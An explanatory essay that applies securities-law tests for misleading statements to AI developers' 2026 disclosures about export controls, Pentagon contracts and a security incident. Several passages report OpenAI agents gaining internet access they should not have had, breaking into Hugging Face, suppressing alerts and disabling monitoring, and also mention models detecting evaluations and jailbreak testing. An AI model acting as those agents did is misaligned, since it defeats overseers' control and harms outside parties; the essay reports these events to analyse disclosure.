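# Candor Obligations for AI Developers Under Legal and Political Pressure

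## Who relies on what AI developers say

A candor obligation is a duty not to leave an audience with a materially false picture, whether by making false statements or by omitting facts. A fact is material if it would matter to a reasonable person's decision. Some candor obligations come from law. Securities law protects people who buy and sell a company's shares, and consumer-deception law (the federal and state rules against unfair or deceptive business practices) protects the company's customers. Other candor obligations are promises a company makes about its own conduct.

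Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made many public statements about military contracts, a government order and several security incidents. People outside the companies had to decide what to do based on these statements.

Much of what a frontier developer tells the public about risk appears in two kinds of document. A safety framework sets out how the company will test its models for severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and what it will do about them. A system card comes out with a particular model and describes its abilities, the tests the company ran and the safeguards it added. OpenAI warned in its April 2025 card for o3 and o4-mini, for example, that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological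 threats. The rest appears in blog posts, social media posts, spokespeople's emails and court filings, which are usually where the public first hears from a company in a dispute.

### What only the company can see

Outsiders can try an AI developer's released models, but its unreleased models, raw test results, customer contracts and incident logs stay inside the company. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by a group of academics whom California's governor asked in 2024 to advise the state on AI policy, relies heavily on this imbalance. (One of the group's three leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.) The group wrote that frontier labs hold the fullest information about their models' capabilities and risks, and that most of what the public knows about developers' practices comes from developers' own disclosures,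 whether voluntary or legally required.

An index scored 14 major developers on openness in 2024. On average, they scored 47% for disclosing risks, 31% for disclosing the measures taken against those risks, and 15% for disclosing the effects of their models once in use. These figures are now two years old, and the index relied partly on reports that the developers themselves submitted.

The gap is widest for models that developers use only internally. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list what outsiders would need to know about the models developers use for their own research: how long the models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and whether anyone has tested if a model can fool its monitors. SB 53, a 2025 California law on frontier AI, requires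 developers to send the state quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, the law does not specify what information about the internal models developers must disclose.

Outside testers narrow the gap somewhat. Government institutes in Britain and the United States have examined safeguards that the public cannot see, and a researcher from METR, an independent evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses in it. But these testers see only what the company agrees to show them. Bommasani and colleagues therefore want developers to disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model, how deep their access went, whether the developer paid them and whether it restricted what they could publish. A regulator who wants more than the company offers needs the legal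 power to compel it. In late September 2026, the California Attorney General's office announced that it had subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation the state had made public the month before (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

### From a test result to a decision

One finding from Anthropic's June 2026 release of its model Fable 5 can be traced as it spread beyond the laboratory. In the weeks before launch, company staff, the US and British governments and several private organizations spent thousands of hours in total trying to get past the model's safeguards. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one specific behavior, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a wide range of blocked behavior. The testers found no universal jailbreak in the time they had, which does not prove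 that none exists.

Anthropic then made the result public in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company wrote that no tester had yet found a universal jailbreak and that the safeguards were substantially more effective than those of any earlier deployed model. It added that someone would probably find one in the future.

A software firm deciding whether to build a product on Fable 5 cannot repeat thousands of hours of testing, so it relies on the claim, and may read only the first half. A legislator weighing a bill on mandatory testing starts from the same claim. If the companies' own tests already catch the serious failures, a mandate may add cost for little benefit, but if they do not, the case for the bill is strong. Bommasani and colleagues argue more generally that governments need to understand developers' safety practices to judge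 whether further intervention is necessary, buy AI responsibly, and aim their limited enforcement resources.

Officials had a source besides Anthropic when they imposed export controls on Fable 5 on June 12. They had learned that researchers at Amazon could prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities that its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique, and the government lifted the controls on June 30. By then, government researchers had tested the safeguards themselves. But the public learned their opinion from Anthropic, whose *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

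Errors can enter anywhere along this route, starting with the test. Bommasani and colleagues note evidence that models can often detect when someone is evaluating them, so a test may understate what a model would do in ordinary use.

Information can also get lost between the people who run a test and those who speak for the company. OpenAI found an example while investigating a break-in at the model-sharing platform Hugging Face by its own AI agents, which carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and gain internet access that it should not have had. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not recognize the significance of what the team had seen. If a spokesperson had asked those leaders that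 week whether the company's test environments were secure, their answer could have been sincere but badly incomplete.

Drafting a statement is another weak point, because someone has to choose which facts to include. On June 12, Anthropic said the Amazon technique had turned up a small number of minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On June 30, it added that in one case the model had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a vulnerability, and that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration. The other models' ability to do this may well make the exploit code unimportant, but a customer who read only the June 12 statement could not weigh either fact.

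Finally, readers can mistake a developer's claim for a stronger one. "No tester has found a universal jailbreak" easily becomes "nobody can jailbreak it" in a headline or a sales meeting. Bommasani and colleagues warn that people may mistake pre-release tests for assurances of safety. Developers can foresee this misreading, and their wording can encourage or prevent it.

### Lies, half-truths, silence and mistakes

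Suppose that testers attack a new model a hundred times and succeed twice. If the company announces that no attack succeeded, and the person writing the announcement knows about the two successes, the company is lying. The same announcement is an honest mistake if the successes were recorded in a log that the writer never saw. If the company announces only that its safeguards stopped 98 attacks, it is telling a half-truth, which is a statement that is literally true but misleading because it omits a fact the audience needs in order to understand it. The company is silent if it publishes nothing about the attacks.

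The lie and the honest mistake in this example use the same words but differ in what the writer knew. The evidence of what the writer knew is in the company's own messages and logs, which outsiders cannot see without a subpoena or a whistleblower. The half-truth is hard to detect for a different reason, because a fact-checker who goes through it sentence by sentence will find nothing wrong.

A company can often justify staying silent. It should not publish instructions for exploiting an unrepaired flaw it has just found in widely used software, for example, and a customer may have a right to keep its contract private. But silence is harder to justify once the company has chosen to speak about the subject, because people then assume they have heard the important part.

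Older industries offer clearer cases than AI does. Bommasani and colleagues recount that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled future global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly described climate projections as uncertain or speculative. They add that they do not mean to attribute the motives of oil or tobacco companies to AI developers. The comparison is useful mainly because litigation and historical research eventually opened the older companies' files, so readers can compare what those companies said publicly with what they knew privately. Nobody outside the AI companies can yet do this for most AI statements from 2026.

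A small example from July shows how hard it can be for outsiders to classify a statement. When OpenAI (2026) first acknowledged its part in the Hugging Face break-in, it wrote that one of the models involved was "an even more capable pre-release model". Many readers would take that to mean a product on its way to market. A week later, the company corrected that impression in an update at the top of the original post, explaining that the model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release. The first wording could have been loose drafting or an accurate phrase in the company's own jargon.

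### The conflicts of 2026

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's summary of the later court opinion. Anthropic had two red lines, uses it said it would not allow for its models, which were lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept the new term, and it refused on February 26. On March 3 he designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a US defense label that bars a supplier's products from military systems and contracts. On March 6 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days. Anthropic released Fable 5, and a less restricted version called Mythos 5, on June 9. The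 government imposed export controls on both models on June 12, and Anthropic suspended them for all users. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned on July 1. Hugging Face disclosed a break-in on July 16. OpenAI connected the break-in to its own models on July 20 and announced this the next day. In late August a federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic, according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic asked the appeals court to reconsider, and on November 20 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, described a rehearing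 by the full court as likely but undecided. On November 16 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident.

### Speaking under pressure

Anthropic received the export-control directive at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday and published its response the same day, whereas a system card takes weeks to write. IBTimes UK's *Why Claude Fable 5 Was Banned Worldwide* reports that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model, citing a single unnamed person familiar with the company. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, and the company had to infer which report had prompted it. Anthropic promised more information within 24 hours. Whoever drafted the statement had to rely on what colleagues knew that evening, and customers needed an explanation before anyone could finish checking it.

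OpenAI had only a little longer in July. It published preliminary findings the day after it made the connection to Hugging Face, and its full technical report followed on August 26. Fortune (2026) described details coming out piecemeal in between, while security researchers and executives pressed the company for its account. Early disclosure of this kind helps other companies defend themselves, but the version most people read is the first, which is also the most likely to need correcting.

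Lawyers worry that an opponent will quote whatever the company publishes. Bonta's complaint shows that the worry is reasonable. Boone (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents inside the company had suppressed alerts and disabled monitoring, as well as its research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer reading that complaint has reason to advise that the next disclosure be shorter. But Bonta also alleged that the full extent of the violations remains unknown because of OpenAI's lack of transparency, so saying less carries a legal risk too. OpenAI's spokesperson answered that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, and pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published.

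Hostile officials change which questions a company has to answer. Reuters reported that President Trump and Hegseth accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons. A company accused in this way will naturally choose facts that rebut the charge, which may not be the facts that a customer or a legislator most needs. If it still hopes to settle, it has another reason to choose its words with the officials in mind.

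Customers and investors read the same text. Anthropic was preparing to go public and, according to Reuters, said the Pentagon's designation had lost it billions of dollars in business and harmed its reputation. When it wrote in June that its safeguards made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already on the market, it was telling customers that the product was safe to go back to, telling investors that the interruption should be short, and disputing the government's reason for the order. A qualification that would have helped one of these audiences could have hurt the company with another.

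Officials are also under pressure, and their statements do not necessarily fill the gaps in developers' accounts. When the export controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune. Anthropic described the same two weeks as a review of the Amazon report and the training of a better filter. The two accounts are compatible, but Lutnick's did not explain what had changed in the model, so the public again depended on the company for that information.

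## How securities law decides whether a statement misleads

Investors who lose money on a company's shares often sue over the company's statements, many of which are literally true. Judges have therefore had to decide how a reasonable reader would understand a statement, which missing facts matter, and how much the company must have known. Their answers can be used as a working test, which a hypothetical case illustrates.

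Suppose Larkfield, a publicly traded frontier developer, sells a model that is supposed to refuse requests for code that attacks computer networks. One weekend a criminal group sends the model 2,000 disguised requests for such code. Larkfield's filter blocks 1,960 and misses 40, and the model answers those 40 with working code. After six hours the company's monitoring team spots the pattern and closes the group's accounts. On Monday Larkfield posts: "An organized group attacked our model this weekend. Our safeguards held." An investor reads the post and buys shares. A week later a newspaper reports the 40 failures and the share price drops.

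### Rule 10b-5

The investor would probably sue under Rule 10b-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the trading of shares. Parts (a) and (c) of the rule, which appears in the eCFR as *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices* (1948), forbid fraudulent schemes and practices. Part (b) forbids "any untrue statement of a material fact" and leaving out a material fact if the omission makes the statements made misleading under the circumstances. All three parts apply only "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security".

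Larkfield's post could violate part (b) in either way. If a reasonable reader would take "held" to mean the attackers got nothing, the post is untrue. If the reader would take it to mean the safeguards ended the attack, the post is true but leaves out the 40 failures.

An investor who sues over a misleading statement must also prove that the misstated or omitted fact was material, that she relied on the statement when she traded, and that it caused her loss. She must show that the defendant acted with scienter, meaning an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud. Federal appeals courts generally accept serious recklessness in place of intent.

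In Larkfield's case, scienter depends largely on who had read the filter's log. If the chief executive read it before approving the post, the investor has strong evidence. If the monitoring team told the executive only that it had closed the accounts, and nobody senior saw the log until Wednesday, the post was an honest mistake and her claim probably fails. The case is harder if the executive knew there was a log and published without asking for it, because the investor and Larkfield would dispute whether that was reckless or merely hasty. Courts also differ on whether they may combine what several employees knew when no single employee knew enough to see that the statement was wrong.

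### Which facts are material

The basic test of materiality comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). Before TSC's shareholders voted on selling the company's assets to National Industries, the two companies sent them a document that one shareholder said left out important facts. The Court held that an omitted fact is material if it is substantially likely that a reasonable shareholder would have considered it important in deciding how to vote. A shareholder does not have to prove that the fact would have changed a vote, but it must be substantially likely that a reasonable investor would have thought it "significantly altered the 'total mix' of information made available".

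The lower court had asked whether a shareholder *might* consider the fact important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, because managers afraid of being sued would "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". A developer that answers every question with a 200-page system card raises the same concern.

Whether a statement misleads also depends on what else the reader has been told. TSC's document did not mention that National's president chaired TSC's board, but it did disclose that National owned 34% of TSC and had nominated five of its ten directors, including the president. Given those disclosures, the Court refused to declare the omission material without a trial. Larkfield would likewise be in a stronger position if its post had linked to an incident report that disclosed the 40 failures on the first page.

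The U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988) is the leading case on when a possible future event is material. Basic, a maker of materials for the steel industry, publicly denied in 1977 that it was negotiating a merger, and twice in 1978 said it knew of no developments that would explain the heavy trading in its shares. It had been in contact with a larger company, Combustion Engineering, since 1976, and in December 1978 its board accepted Combustion's offer of $46 a share. Shareholders who had sold in the meantime sued. Basic argued that merger talks are immaterial until the two sides agree on price and structure. The Court rejected that cutoff and held that materiality depends on weighing the probability that the event will occur against its magnitude for the company.

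Suppose Larkfield is worth $40 billion. On Sunday its engineers tell the board that there is a 10% chance that the attackers' disguise works against the filter generally, in which case Larkfield will have to withdraw the model for three months and lose $10 billion in value. The expected loss is $1 billion, or 2.5% of the company's value. The engineers also think it 95% likely that Larkfield will have to refund $2 million to annoyed customers, for an expected loss of $1.9 million, or about 0.005% of the company's value. A reasonable investor would care far more about the withdrawal, even though the refunds are much more likely.

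Suppose that on Sunday night the engineers find the disguise depended on a single bug and fix it. If the chance of a withdrawal falls to 0.1%, the expected loss falls to $10 million, or 0.025% of the company's value. Larkfield could then reasonably argue that the risk of a withdrawal was immaterial by Monday, though its past-tense claim that the safeguards "held" would be no more accurate than before.

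In *Basic*, the Supreme Court wrote of balancing probability against magnitude and endorsed an advisory committee's warning that no numerical formula can settle materiality. NYU School of Law's summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the test as multiplying the two, but that arithmetic is only an aid. The Court also confined its ruling to merger talks, although the balancing test came from an earlier appeals court decision about uncertain events in general. Outsiders rarely have the company's estimates to multiply. The Court suggested that judges look at what people at the top of the company were doing, such as passing board resolutions or instructing bankers. An emergency meeting of Larkfield's board on Sunday would be good evidence that the directors took the risk seriously, whatever Monday's post said.

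Larkfield might answer that a filter that stops 98% of hostile requests is working normally. The drug company Matrixx tried a similar defense after receiving reports that users of its cold remedy Zicam had lost their sense of smell. It argued that such reports could not be material unless they showed a statistically significant increase in risk. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test For Federal Securities Law Claims* (2011), a law firm's note on the case, explains that the Supreme Court refused to draw that line. So a few failures can be material if they are bad enough. But if the 40 answers had contained only code that any textbook prints, the omission would probably be immaterial, and Larkfield would not have broken the rule even if "held" was false. In *Basic*, the Court expressly rejected the idea that denying an insignificant fact makes it significant.

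### Silence and half-truths

If Larkfield had posted nothing on Monday, the investor would have no claim under part (b), however important the 40 failures were. The U.S. Supreme Court settled this in *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored a fuel oil typically containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule that would cap the sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, and its share price fell about 41%. An investor, Moab, argued that SEC reporting rules had required Macquarie to disclose the threat, and that breaking those rules was enough for a fraud claim.

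The Court unanimously disagreed. Even when another rule requires disclosure, an investor suing under part (b) must identify a statement that the missing fact made misleading. Justice Sotomayor compared a child who does not tell his parents that he ate a whole cake with one who tells them he had dessert. Part (b) covers only statements like the second child's. Macquarie could still have faced consequences for its silence, because the SEC can enforce its own reporting rules, and a different statute makes companies liable for leaving required facts out of the registration statement they file before selling shares.

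"No comment" generally counts as silence too, according to a footnote in *Basic*. But the Court recognized that a company's habits can give the phrase a meaning. If Larkfield had announced "no failures" after each of its last ten attacks and said "no comment" after the eleventh, readers would infer that something had failed. A company that wants "no comment" to reveal nothing has to say it even when there were no failures.

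Silence would have protected Larkfield, but once it posted that its safeguards "held", it had a duty to add whatever readers needed to understand the claim. The courts have not settled how much a company must add. In Moab's case, the appeals court wrote that a company that speaks on a topic must tell the whole truth about it. The Supreme Court did not review that part of the ruling and declined to define when a statement becomes a half-truth, but it repeated that the rule does not require companies to disclose all material information.

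One more sentence would probably have kept Larkfield's post from misleading readers: "Our filter missed 40 of 2,000 requests, and the attackers obtained working code before we closed their accounts." Readers could then judge whether "held" was a fair word. Adding only that the filter blocked 98% of the requests would help much less, because readers still wouldn't know that the other 2% had produced working code. Larkfield could safely leave out how the attackers disguised their requests. That detail would help other attackers and would hardly change an investor's view of what happened.

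### "We believe our safeguards held"

Companies often phrase claims of this kind as opinions. The U.S. Supreme Court set out when that protects them in *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which supplied drugs to nursing homes, had said in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought shares argued that the stated belief was false.

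The Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it proves wrong, since "we believe" allows for error. But a statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not hold the opinion, or if it contains a false statement of fact. If the filter missed any request, "We believe our safeguards held because the filter blocked every request" contains a false statement of fact, even if everyone at Larkfield believes the safeguards held.

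*Omnicare* matters most for its holding that an omission can make a sincere opinion misleading, because a reasonable reader may take the opinion to imply something about how the speaker reached it. The Court gave the example of a company that writes "We believe our conduct is lawful" without disclosing that it hadn't consulted a lawyer, or that its lawyers had advised the opposite. But the opinion need not have unanimous support inside the company. If one junior attorney had doubts and six senior colleagues approved, the company could leave the doubts out, even if the junior attorney later proved right.

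So "We believe our safeguards held" would mislead if nobody at Larkfield had opened the filter's log, since readers would expect someone to have looked. It would also mislead if the head of security had written to the chief executive on Sunday to say the safeguards had failed. The statement would probably be acceptable if six senior engineers had read all 40 answers and judged them useless to an attacker, over the objection of one junior analyst.

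How much an opinion implies depends on where and how the company gives it. Investors expect more care in a formal filing than in an offhand remark, and they consider the hedges and warnings around the opinion. They also expect more checking behind a precise statement. In the Supreme Court's example, an executive who believes the company has "1.3 million TVs" in its warehouse seems to have checked more closely than one who believes it has enough to meet demand. A late-night social media post from Larkfield would imply less checking than the same sentence in a system card, though exact figures would make the post imply more.

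*Omnicare* arose under the law on registration statements, which does not require proof of intent. An investor using its reasoning under Rule 10b-5 would still have to prove scienter. Justice Scalia, who agreed with only part of the decision, thought the majority read too much into opinions. According to the law firm Wiggin and Dana's summary, he believed that an opinion usually implies nothing about the speaker's reasons or research, except when it comes from an expert, such as a lawyer giving legal advice or a jeweler valuing a ring. The majority answered that a company speaking about its own business is in the expert's position, because it knows things an ordinary investor cannot find out. That answer is convincing in Larkfield's case, because Larkfield had the only copy of the log.

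### Puffery, predictions and risks that have already happened

Puffery is praise so vague that the law assumes no reasonable person relies on it, such as "We are passionate about safety." The *Omnicare* opinion contrasts puffery with a claim that a company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market, which is definite enough to check. Larkfield's claim that its safeguards "held" falls somewhere between the two. "Our safeguards hold up" might pass as boasting on a recruiting page. But Larkfield made its claim two days after a particular attack, in answer to the question everyone was asking, and the company's records can confirm or refute it. A judge would probably treat it as a statement of fact.

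Predictions get more protection. Under a 1995 statute, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, investors generally cannot sue a listed company over a forward-looking statement if the company identifies it as forward-looking and adds meaningful warnings about what could make it wrong. Even without such warnings, the investor must prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. The protection does not cover initial public offerings or claims about the past, so Larkfield could not use it to defend "held". It could use it to defend "we expect our safeguards to stop attacks like this one", provided the warnings were specific. "No safeguard is perfect" would be too general, but Larkfield could warn that "attackers have found a disguise that our filter does not yet recognize".

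Courts disagree about whether a company can be liable for a prediction it knows is wrong if it also gives warnings. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held in the Cutera case (2010) that the speaker's state of mind is irrelevant if the warnings are meaningful. The D.C. Circuit held in the Harman case (2015) that warnings are not meaningful if they mislead about what has already happened. The two positions may be closer than they sound, because the Ninth Circuit would still have to decide whether a warning that conceals a known failure is meaningful.

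The same difficulty arises when a company lists its risks. Suppose Larkfield's next filing warns that "attackers could get past our safeguards" without mentioning that they already have. Alphabet, Google's parent company, faced a claim of this kind after Google discovered a flaw that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, reports that the Ninth Circuit let the claim proceed because Alphabet had allegedly described a risk as hypothetical when it had already occurred. Alphabet's quarterly reports also stated that there were "no material changes" to its risks. According to Jenkins (2021), the judges found it plausible that a reasonable investor would conclude from this statement that Google had not discovered a breach.

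The Ninth Circuit extended this reasoning in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Facebook had warned that outsiders could misuse its users' data when, the shareholders alleged, the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In an earlier version of the opinion, *Amalgamated Bank, et al v. Facebook, Inc., et al* (2023), the judges threw out claims about other warnings, including one about security breaches, because the shareholders had not alleged that those risks had materialized by the time of the filing. Both the Alphabet and the Facebook rulings decided only that the investors' allegations were sufficient for the cases to proceed.

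Other courts are more lenient. In a 2015 case against Yum! Brands, the Sixth Circuit reasoned that a list of risks is about what might happen, not whether any of those risks has already occurred. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal and then dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

After the Alphabet ruling, Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* advised companies to consider adding a disclaimer that the risks they describe may already have materialized. The disclaimer may protect Larkfield in court, but the investor would learn nothing about the weekend from it. Larkfield would inform her by replacing "could get past" with "have got past, and could again".

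### Correcting and updating

Larkfield's duties may continue after Monday. Suppose the chief executive honestly believed that nothing had got through, and the log arrives on Wednesday. The company now knows that its post was wrong from the start, and many federal courts recognize a duty to correct such a statement.

If the filter really had blocked all 2,000 requests, but another group got through two weeks later with a new disguise, the post would have been true when published and would now be out of date. Courts are split on whether the company must then update it. In a 1995 case against Cummins Engine, the Seventh Circuit accepted a duty to correct but rejected a duty to update, reasoning that the rule applies to a statement as of the time the company makes it. In a 1997 case against Quaker Oats, the Third Circuit let investors pursue a claim that the company should have updated its published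 debt target once it was planning an acquisition that would push its debt well above that target. Courts that accept a duty to update generally keep it narrow. It would probably not cover "Our safeguards held this weekend", but it might cover "Nobody has ever got past our safeguards" if the company left that claim on a sales page.

The uncertainty arises partly because Rule 10b-5 does not expressly require companies to correct earlier communications that have become false or misleading, whereas the SEC's rule on shareholder votes, which the Supreme Court quoted in *TSC*, does. However, as Jenkins notes, the quarterly report form requires listed companies to update the risks in their annual report for any material changes.

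### From investors to users and legislators

Rule 10b-5 protects people deciding whether to buy or sell securities. A hospital that uses Larkfield's model, or a legislator who votes against a testing bill because Larkfield said the safeguards "held", has no protection under the rule. Using the same tests to judge what Larkfield told them therefore needs a justification.

The best reason to apply these tests to AI developers is that the tests did not originate with the stock market. In *TSC*, the Supreme Court discussed an older test from tort law, which asks whether a reasonable person would attach importance to a fact in deciding what to do. The half-truth example in *Macquarie* comes from contract law, in which a seller of land mentions two new roads that may be built nearby but not a third that might cut through the property. *Omnicare* relies on the general law of misrepresentation, including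 an 1884 English judgment which reasoned that when one side knows the facts better, its opinion implies that it knows facts that justify the opinion. These ideas concern how people understand someone who knows more than they do, and AI developers know more than the users and legislators who depend on them. The Court has itself moved the materiality test from one kind of decision to another, writing it for shareholder votes in *TSC* and applying it to share trading in *Basic* twelve years later.

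One serious objection is that a model's users, unlike investors, have no common aim. Investors mostly want a good return, so a court can imagine a reasonable investor. But the 40 failures might be irrelevant to a novelist and decisive for a hospital. If a fact counts as material whenever it matters to somebody, almost every fact is material, and disclosures would bury users in trivial information, as the Court feared would happen to shareholders in *TSC*.

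Reliance is also harder to prove when the audience is Congress. In *Basic*, the Supreme Court allowed courts to presume that investors had relied on a public misstatement. It reasoned that the share price in a well-developed market reflects public information, so a misstatement affects even investors who never read it. Legislators' votes have no equivalent to the share price, so anyone who claims that a statement misled Congress has to show that somebody there heard it and acted on it.

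The political setting also differs because people in a political fight know that a company is arguing its case and may discount what it says. The Supreme Court noted in *Basic* that much of the older law of fraud reflects "the ethics of bargaining between distrustful adversaries", who are expected to look after themselves. But a skeptical legislator may suspect that "held" is generous and still have no way to learn that the number was 40.

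Finally, borrowing from securities law could make the standard too weak. The law can permit silence under Rule 10b-5 because other rules require listed companies to file regular reports. A developer's users and legislators have no comparably complete set of reports, so if Larkfield says nothing about the weekend, they may never hear of it.

On balance, securities law's tests for what a statement means apply well to AI developers' statements to users and legislators, provided that whoever applies them first identifies the audience and the decision it faces. The permission to stay silent applies poorly, and the rules on reliance and damages hardly apply at all. A statement that fails the tests is misleading in the ordinary sense, but whether it is also unlawful depends on other laws.

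### Questions to put to a public statement

1. Who was the audience, and what decision could the statement have affected?
2. What would a reasonable member of that audience take it to mean, and is that definite enough to check?
3. On that reading, was it true when the company made it?
4. Which facts did the company leave out, and would any of them have significantly changed the picture, given how likely and how serious the consequences were?
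5. If the company gave an opinion, what had it done to find out, and what contrary evidence did it have?
6. If the company described a risk or made a prediction, had the bad outcome already happened, and how specific were the warnings?
7. What did the people who approved the statement know, and what could they easily have found out?
8. What has the company learned since, and did it correct or update the statement where the original audience would see it?

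## Statements about military contracts: OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the evening of February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a deal to put OpenAI's models on the Pentagon's classified networks. The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) quotes Altman's claim that the agreement included "human responsibility for the use of force" and prohibitions on domestic mass surveillance. These sounded like the same limits that the Pentagon had just broken with Anthropic over.

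OpenAI employees, customers and legislators had to decide whether to believe Altman without being able to read either company's contract. Many of the employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic and now had to judge their own company's deal. Customers were choosing between ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which became the most downloaded free app in Apple's store that weekend. Legislators had to judge whether existing law on government surveillance was good enough. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI said government rules barred it from publishing its full contract because the contract was for a classified system. Anthropic had not published its contract either.

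### OpenAI's claims of February 28

The next day OpenAI explained the deal in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The post listed three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions. It also printed two paragraphs of the contract, which it called "the relevant language". The table pairs four of the post's claims with the published wording that comes closest to supporting each.

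| Claim in the post | Closest published wording |
|---|---|
| Mass surveillance of Americans "cannot happen" | No "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information as consistent with these authorities" |
| Use in autonomous weapons "cannot happen" | No independent direction of such weapons where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control" |
| The contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today" | Use must be "consistent with applicable law"; one Pentagon directive carries a date |
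| The contract makes explicit that mass domestic surveillance is not a lawful use | None |

The first published sentence of the contract lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes". The clauses that follow mostly forbid what the law or the Pentagon's own policy already forbids. Judging by the published text, the claim that mass surveillance "cannot happen" therefore holds only to the extent that the law prohibits it.

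That law has a large gap. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that the government may lawfully buy people's data from brokers, and that no law stops it from analyzing the data in bulk with AI. Two days before OpenAI's post, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble them into a picture of any person's life. OpenAI's post has a section answering that statement, so the company knew of the objection. Its answer said that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, but did not mention purchased data.

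Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, went further. When a user on X asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon analyze commercially available data at scale, she replied that the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". As The Intercept points out, a declassified 2022 report by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence describes the Defense Department, among others, collecting such data. Mulligan's reply was untrue on any ordinary reading. It is unclear whether she knew this, though a reader would expect a former Pentagon and Justice Department official to know. In a public question session that weekend, she answered more accurately that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available datasets".

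The post's full phrase was "we are confident that this cannot happen", which is an opinion, but readers could reasonably assume that OpenAI had good grounds for it. The company named three main grounds, which were its contract, existing law and its "safety stack", meaning the filters and other checks around a model. The contract and existing law left open the use of purchased data. The safety stack did not fully exist yet, as Fortune reported that OpenAI still planned to build the technical systems. On March 4 OpenAI's Connie LaRossa said that the terms of the safeguards "are still being negotiated". OpenAI could fairly have said "We expect our safeguards to prevent this once we have built them", but by writing "cannot happen" it told employees and customers that the matter was settled.

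The claim about weapons has somewhat better support, because OpenAI agreed to provide its models only through the cloud, not on "edge" devices such as drones. The post said fully autonomous weapons would require edge deployment. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous writers who consulted a national security lawyer, objects that a model in the cloud could steer a drone remotely, as a human pilot does. The contract clause adds little, because it applies only where law or policy already requires human control. The Pentagon's main policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not define "appropriate". The cloud limit keeps the models off the weapon itself, but that is less than the post promised.

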